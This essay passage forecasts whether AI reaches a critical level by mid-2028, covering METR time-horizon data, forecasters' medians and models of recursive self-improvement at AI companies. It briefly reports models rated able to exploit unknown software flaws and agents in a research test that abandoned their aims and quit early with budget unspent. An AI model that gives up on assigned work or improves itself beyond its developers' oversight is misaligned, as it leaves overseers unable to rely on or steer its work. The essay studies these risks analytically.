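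The AI deadlines that have passed do poorly on this test. Nobody paused in 2023, so the pause letter can't have prevented anything by causing a pause. SB 53 had been in force for only four months when Anthropic's deadline expired, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Companies' own safeguards may well have stopped some people from misusing models, but Anthropic adopted its scaling policy in September 2023, more than a year before it set the deadline.

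The defence could be much stronger for the current warnings. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and some companies have already paused parts of their work in 2026. If they do so again for most of 2027 and critical AI does not arrive, that will not show the forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met. A sceptic may reasonably suspect an excuse. Both sides could settle this by agreeing on what counts as a substantial slowdown, such as a stated number of months without training a larger model, before anyone knows whether the forecasters will need the defence.

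## Will AI capabilities reach a critical level within eighteen months?

People who expect critical AI soon most often cite a graph by METR, the organisation that tested Claude Mythos Preview. It plots the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length has doubled every few months. If the doubling continues, AI in June 2028 will be able to complete projects that take a skilled person weeks, months or even years. How long those projects are depends mostly on the doubling time, and METR's data are compatible with several doubling times.

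### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on a set of tasks. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

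P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person and *β* sets how quickly the chance falls. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the horizons are exactly 16 and 4 hours, *β* is 1, and the curve gives the model a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

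A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The model's success rate on 16-hour tasks is about 50% on average, but it varies by task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

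In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from those estimates. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
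| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable at this length |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of hard tasks. It can only find a model's limit with tasks that the model fails, and only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra works at METR, but she says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The journalist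 Timothy B. Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks is unreliable.

METR has since extended the test and published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The trend therefore continued beyond the range of the old test, but the models did much worse on work that needs judgement.

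### Eighteen months of doubling

If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every *d* months, then after *n* months it is 16 × 2^(*n*/*d*) hours. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several recent estimates are about four months. The table converts the results into 40-hour working weeks.

| Doubling time | After 18 months of growth from 16 hours | In June 2028, counting from March 2026 |
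|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 95 hours (2.4 weeks) | 230 hours (6 weeks) |
| 4 months | 360 hours (9 weeks) | 1,720 hours (43 weeks) |
| 89 days | 1,140 hours (28 weeks) | 9,600 hours (about 5 years) |

The last column covers 27 months because METR measured Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon nine months before the present window opens, and the window runs to June 2028. The fastest doubling time gives a horizon about twelve times as long as the slowest does after 18 months, and about forty times as long after 27.

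Small changes in method greatly affect the forecast. In January, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although AI had not improved between the two calculations. At 109 days, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 520 hours in eighteen months, less than half of what the new estimate gives.

Each doubling may also represent a different gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved only a little in 2023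 or 2024 could have crossed most of the range between 2 and 30 minutes, making its progress look much larger than it was.

That weakens the 89-day figure, because the best models of early 2024 were still on the flat stretch, but it weakens the four-month figure much less. Between February and November 2025 the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was in the range where Fithian found difficulty rising normally. Two models are a small sample, but four months seems the most defensible doubling time for a projection, with seven months as the cautious alternative.

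More cautious forecasts have not done well lately. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### A steady trend needs a threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5 scored 150 about a year earlier. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report,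 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The index provides a rough check on the doubling time. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.8 to 4.3 months. Both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

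If the index keeps rising at this rate, it will be between 190 and 194 in June 2028, and it will gain about as much in the eighteen months before then as in the eighteen months after. A steady rise gives no reason to single out one period unless capabilities reach a critical level during it. Predicting when that will happen requires knowing where the critical level is, and AI researchers can measure capabilities much better than they can locate that level. A change in the rate would also matter, and the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic may be one.

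In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose one threshold for a critical level. They suggest that planners should abandon the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. AI would reach that threshold by June 2028 even if the length of the tasks it can complete, as measured by METR, doubled only every seven months.

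Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses a much higher threshold. His milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks this requires from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, nine doublings from Mythos Preview's 4 hours. AI would reach that horizon around May 2028 if it doubles every 89 days, in March 2029 if it doubles every four months, and in mid-2031 if it doubles every seven months. Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months but gave mid-2028 as his median, so he must expect the doubling time to shorten.

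Thresholds also differ by field. In cyber security, AI companies have already crossed one they set themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the newest models were beating the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. OpenAI had rated a model "High" for cyber risk in February as a precaution, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its top level. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of the next version to 17 November, and OpenAI also rated that version Critical.

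AI is further from a critical level in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra only High for biological and chemical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the assessment in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. AI is unusually well suited to finding software flaws because a model can learn within seconds whether it has broken a program. Someone making a biological weapon has to grow it in a laboratory and may wait weeks to learn that it failed.

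OpenAI's "Critical" level is a lower bar than critical AI as defined in section 1. GPT-6 Astra reached the company's top level for hacking in September, three months before the window opened, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and continued to release models. Attacks may still follow, but reaching that level did not settle the outcome of AI as a whole, and a model that reaches the same level in biology in 2027 would not necessarily settle it either. The claim about eighteen months needs a threshold with wider consequences, and the usual candidate is AI that can do most of the work of AI research.

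### Half the time, on tidy tasks

A 50% success rate would be too low for work such as accounting. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard mainly delays when AI reaches a given horizon and has less effect on the growth rate. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% cuts Mythos Preview's horizon from 16 hours to 4, which is two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate. If the curve relating success rate to task length held up to 99%, the horizon would be about ten minutes. At the same growth rate, AI would then take a little over two years, until about June 2028, to do 16-hour tasks with 99% reliability.

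METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Some uses don't require 99% reliability. A hacker whose AI fails half the time can run it again, and a programmer can often test code before using it, but a hospital that lets AI change prescriptions can't work this way. Unreliability is therefore a weaker objection in the fields where AI is already most dangerous than in the rest of the economy. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, points out that a new record won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control.

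The tasks are a bigger problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are so contrived, and METR's sample of human testers so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. METR concedes much of this criticism of the tasks. A computer scores every task, and few involve penalties for mistakes or interaction with other people. The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. An expert who knew the project might need far less time.

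Witkin goes too far in saying that the graph has almost no substance. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the evidence supports the trend but doesn't justify quoting one number for AI in general.

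Naam makes a more precise objection, using figures from inside the companies. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed fixed, progress on real work would follow the same trend with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or twenty months if horizons double every four months, which would be enough to move many milestones beyond the eighteen-month window. Naam argues that the gap is also growing, which would mean that the trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work.

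Data from OpenAI suggest that Naam is right about dependable work and that METR's trend is a fair guide to what AI can sometimes do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, but an 80% horizon that grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This evidence is weak, because the fit uses only four numbers and the 80% figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported.

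In partial defence of its agents, OpenAI says its staff may give them different tasks as models improve. If the tasks get harder each month, the success rate can stay flat even while the agents improve. Success also varies by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The newest tests of judgement support the sceptics. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, told reporters that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work. In a similar trial at Epoch, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff actually do. None of the models, including the two that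 lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Critical AI probably has to decide which tasks are worth doing as well as finish long tasks that someone else has defined, and METR's graph covers only the ability to finish them.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters weigh all this very differently, partly because they are forecasting different things. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, as section 2 described, everyone in their group expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody slowed down.

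Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, runs two well-known questions about general AI. The first asks when a "weakly general" system will pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game. The second requires a system that can also write good code, pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and assemble a model car from instructions. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

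In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median estimate for the year was 2050, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, said 2047.

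Where forecasters gave only a median, the table uses the constant-hazard formula from section 1 to convert it into a rough probability of reaching the milestone within the eighteen-month window. The table assumes that none of the milestones has been reached by December 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Rough chance by June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures group, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a slowdown | 2027 | above 50% |
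| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 45% |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | 25% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 | 3% to 4% |

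Forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A system that could write all of Anthropic's code but not match a good trial lawyer would meet Kokotajlo's milestone but not the panel's. Wording matters even within one survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 poll of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different phrasings of the same question can move answers by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on a definition would not settle the argument.

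There is good reason to think the panel's dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra also underestimated progress on METR's test. Respondents to Epoch's 2025 survey slightly overestimated the best coding score, but most forecasting errors in 2026 have been underestimates.

Even a large correction to the panel's forecast would leave it far from Kokotajlo's. If the experts' expected wait were halved, moving their median to 2038, the chance of reaching their milestone in this window would rise only from 3% or 4% to about 7%. Evidence that they underestimate test scores is also weaker evidence that they underestimate progress towards the milestone, which depends on the kind of judgement that METR and Epoch found lacking. A forecast of an even chance by mid-2028 depends on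 progress speeding up considerably, which Kokotajlo's group expects to happen because AI will take over the research.

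## Could AI speed up its own development in that time?

Kokotajlo's group expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems speed up further research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

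Good left out the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If difficulty rises faster than ability, progress slows even when machines do all the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out which rises faster. They study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps progress speeding up without additional people or chips. A company could automate all of its research without achieving this.

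### The growth condition

The loop begins when researchers find better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computing power. Training a model to the level of GPT-2, released in 2019, now takes about a 700th of the time it took then. Their company uses the computing power it saved to train a more capable model. That model does more of the research, or does it better, and finds further improvements.

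Economists measure the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if the three elasticities multiply to more than one:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, or how much extra algorithmic efficiency 1% more research effort eventually produces. It is low when new ideas are quickly getting harder to find. *e* is how much research effort rises when models become 1% more capable, where effort combines people, AI agents and experiments. *c* is how much capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

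Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate these values. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has about tripled every year, as have research staff and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on that index, which makes *c* about 6.5. The product then exceeds one if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

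They estimate that the actual gain has been at most 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, nobody could show conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded.

If each point raises research effort by 15%, the loop roughly sustains itself. An algorithm that doubles efficiency adds 4.5 points, which nearly doubles research effort and, in time, nearly doubles efficiency again. At 9% a point, the same first doubling leads to further gains of 47%, 24% and 13%. The gains keep shrinking, and efficiency rises almost fivefold in total.

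Both percentages are uncertain. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and it is very likely too high. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. But the 15% threshold may also be too high. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one recent estimate suggests, instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. However, research effort has probably been growing faster lately too, which raises the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think *e* is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

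A company could progress extremely rapidly without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If the three terms multiply to 0.5 and staff and chips keep growing steadily, the model implies that capability eventually grows twice as fast as it would if AI did no research. At 0.9, it grows ten times as fast. Progress would slow down if the company stopped adding people and chips.

The formula also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that capability can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If finding an improvement, training a model with it and putting that model to work takes six months, only three rounds fit between December 2026 and June 2028. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number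 would fit into the first year. Training runs take time, so the generation time seems likely to have a minimum, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

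Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so almost all of the rise came between March and August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require Claude, working alone, to pick a problem, choose a response, test a solution and deploy it. Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

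Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the index as the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the share of work that AI leads is different from the speedup it provides. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup from automating part of a job. If AI takes over a share *p* of the job's time and finishes that part instantly, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. For 26%, that is 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The actual speedup from the work Claude leads must be lower, because a person still writes the prompt and checks the result.

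The calculation ignores the work on which Claude only collaborates, about 64% of the total. If AI halves the time needed for that work and removes the 26% entirely, 42% of the original time remains, and research goes about 2.4 times as fast.

Under Amdahl's law, the effects of automation can also arrive late and suddenly. Automating half the work at most doubles the speed, while automating 90% can increase it up to tenfold and automating 95% up to twentyfold. A company could therefore automate most of its research with little gain in speed, then speed up dramatically as it automates the last human tasks.

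Those tasks are already causing delays at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an internal study from October, which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

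By August these interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the staff who directed them. A Russian account of the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that these are hours of computing and tool use, which don't prove that the work was useful. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

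OpenAI's figures are similar. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

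OpenAI's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would be able to set its own research questions. To get there from the intern, OpenAI has to automate setting research questions, which is the part of research its staff currently delegate least.

### Waiting for computing power

Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for its experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or sixfold in eighteen months. If the number of AI agents doing research grows a thousandfold in the same time, each will have far fewer chips to test ideas on. The agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July that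 the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce there. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allotted to Astra training and experiments fell by 59% within a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

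How much this limits the loop depends on whether better researchers can manage with fewer experiments. If they can choose the right experiment more often, intelligence partly replaces chips. Otherwise, adding AI researchers soon achieves very little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but the results were inconclusive. As an easy substitute, the new paper suggests that AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

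Better algorithms may also need more chips before they are useful. Much of the past gain in efficiency appears only in very large models, so a company could discover an excellent algorithm in 2027 but have to wait for new data centres before benefiting from it.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Training then needs about half as much computing power, and further work on that process can save little more. Some of the things that AI is best at improving also have a limit. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. An observer who saw the pace double in the middle of such a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

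### Has the pace changed?

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes how METR later made the estimate that persuaded Kokotajlo's group to move its forecasts forward. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's information on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On the company's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

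This is better evidence than a count of agent hours because it measures the models that the research produced, but it has serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in supporting its conclusions, saying it would help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

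If the estimate is right, Anthropic would make as much progress in the eighteen months to June 2028 as it would have made in about 34 months at the old rate. A feedback loop can easily double the pace of progress without being self-sustaining. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant and that progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more.

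### Open-ended research

AI does very well at research tasks that a computer can score. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models.

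There is no such score for choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web, but it couldn't look up the researchers' answers because they weren't online. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

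The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished hours early with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

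The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all of the same failures, so the agent software probably did not cause them. But both models are now out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer ones.

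These failures matter a great deal for the loop because an agent that keeps working on a dead end wastes chips as well as time, and more copies would waste more of both. The results fit what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, coding and mathematics while its broader abilities lag behind. That could still transform hacking within eighteen months. It would be less likely to produce critical AI unless the narrow system found an algorithm that also improved its broader abilities, which the researchers think is possible.

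### What would settle it by mid-2028

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and eighteen others published a paper on this subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it says that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark had gone further in May, telling Axios that there was a 60% or better chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. If the monthly chance stays constant and this hasn't happened before this December, the 60% figure implies about a 40% chance that it will happen by June 2028.

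Ramez Naam objects that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger before progress could sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues, 9% a point against a required 15%, imply that it would have to become only about 1.7 times stronger. A smaller boost from AI could explain the whole difference. The formula would give Naam's range if models had raised total research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points, instead of fourfold. His range is plausible, because a fourfold gain in one's own coding could easily shrink that much once experiments, meetings and dead ends are included, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

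The extrapolations and Naam's objection could both be right. By 2028, AI might complete well-defined projects that take months, while people still choose the projects and chips still limit the experiments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a similar path, where people still set the direction and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic treats full self-improvement as a separate scenario.

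Several measurements could tell the two views apart.

| Measurement | Latest result | If the loop is becoming self-sustaining | If bottlenecks hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace compared with 2024–25 | 1.9 times | Keeps climbing with each new model, without faster growth in chips | Levels off |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | At most about 9% | Above about 15% in controlled trials | Well below 15% |
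| Research at AL5 | None | A substantial and growing share | Little or none |
| Shadow evaluations | Both papers rejected | Original authors would accept most papers | Agents still fail on judgement |

The first row is probably the most informative, because a loop below the threshold settles at some multiple of the old pace, whereas one above it keeps accelerating. Two or three more estimates like METR's, made six months apart, would show which is happening, if Anthropic allows them and METR can publish more of the evidence. The share of work that Claude leads will be less informative. If the ratio of work it leads to work it doesn't keeps growing at the rate seen between February and August, the share will pass 90% early in 2027, but the remaining tenth could still limit the overall pace.

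OpenAI's own schedule fits poorly with the strongest claim about this window, that self-improvement will settle the outcome before June 2028. An automated researcher that begins work in March 2028 would have only three months. If a round of self-improvement takes six months, the first model it helps to build will appear after the window closes. Self-improvement would therefore have to take hold during 2027, well before OpenAI expects to finish the system that would carry it out.

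## Will progress slow down later if it does not get there first?

As section 1 noted, the broad facts about this century give no reason to treat 2027 differently from 2029, but the growth of AI's inputs might. Companies are increasing the money and chips they put into AI at a rate that nobody can sustain for long. AI may therefore advance as much in one year now as it will in several years later on. If it does not reach a critical level before the growth slows, it could take much longer to get there, and the hazard rate would peak early, which is what makes a period special.

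### This decade or much later

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the argument its best-known form in 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to put so much probability on a single decade, because people tend to think their own time is special. He changed his mind by measuring the distance to AGI in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) instead of years. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade at its fastest. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years to the end of 2027, and by more than ten over the decade.

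Aschenbrenner thought companies could make most of these gains only once. They can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion or even $1 trillion on a computing cluster, but after that their spending can hardly outgrow the economy. Engineers can replace general-purpose processors with chips designed for AI, but the gains from doing so end once the chips are fully specialised. AI companies can hire most of the best young scientists, but then few remain to hire. He was least sure about algorithms, where he expected slower progress but no hard limit. If the present expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he wrote, "it might be a long way out". He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median date, but thought the single most likely year had to be around the end of this decade.

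Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar case in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025). Each year, training compute was growing about fourfold and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold. Todd expected this growth to continue until 2028 and run into limits between 2028 and 2032. He considered transformative AI by about 2030 and a slowdown roughly equally likely, though his estimate for the first varied from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

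He also estimated that if computing and efficiency grew by only 50% a year, a leap like GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than fourteen years instead of two and a half. That is right only if their combined growth is 50%. If each grows by 50%, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the leap takes seven or eight years, which is still a severe slowdown.

The spending figures in both essays are now out of date. Todd wrote that companies would spend tens of billions of dollars on clusters for the models of 2028, and that a further tenfold increase, to hundreds of billions, would exceed their annual profits and resemble the Apollo programme in scale. Companies' total spending passed that level well before 2028, although they use much of the new equipment to serve customers rather than train one enormous model.

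### How long can spending grow?
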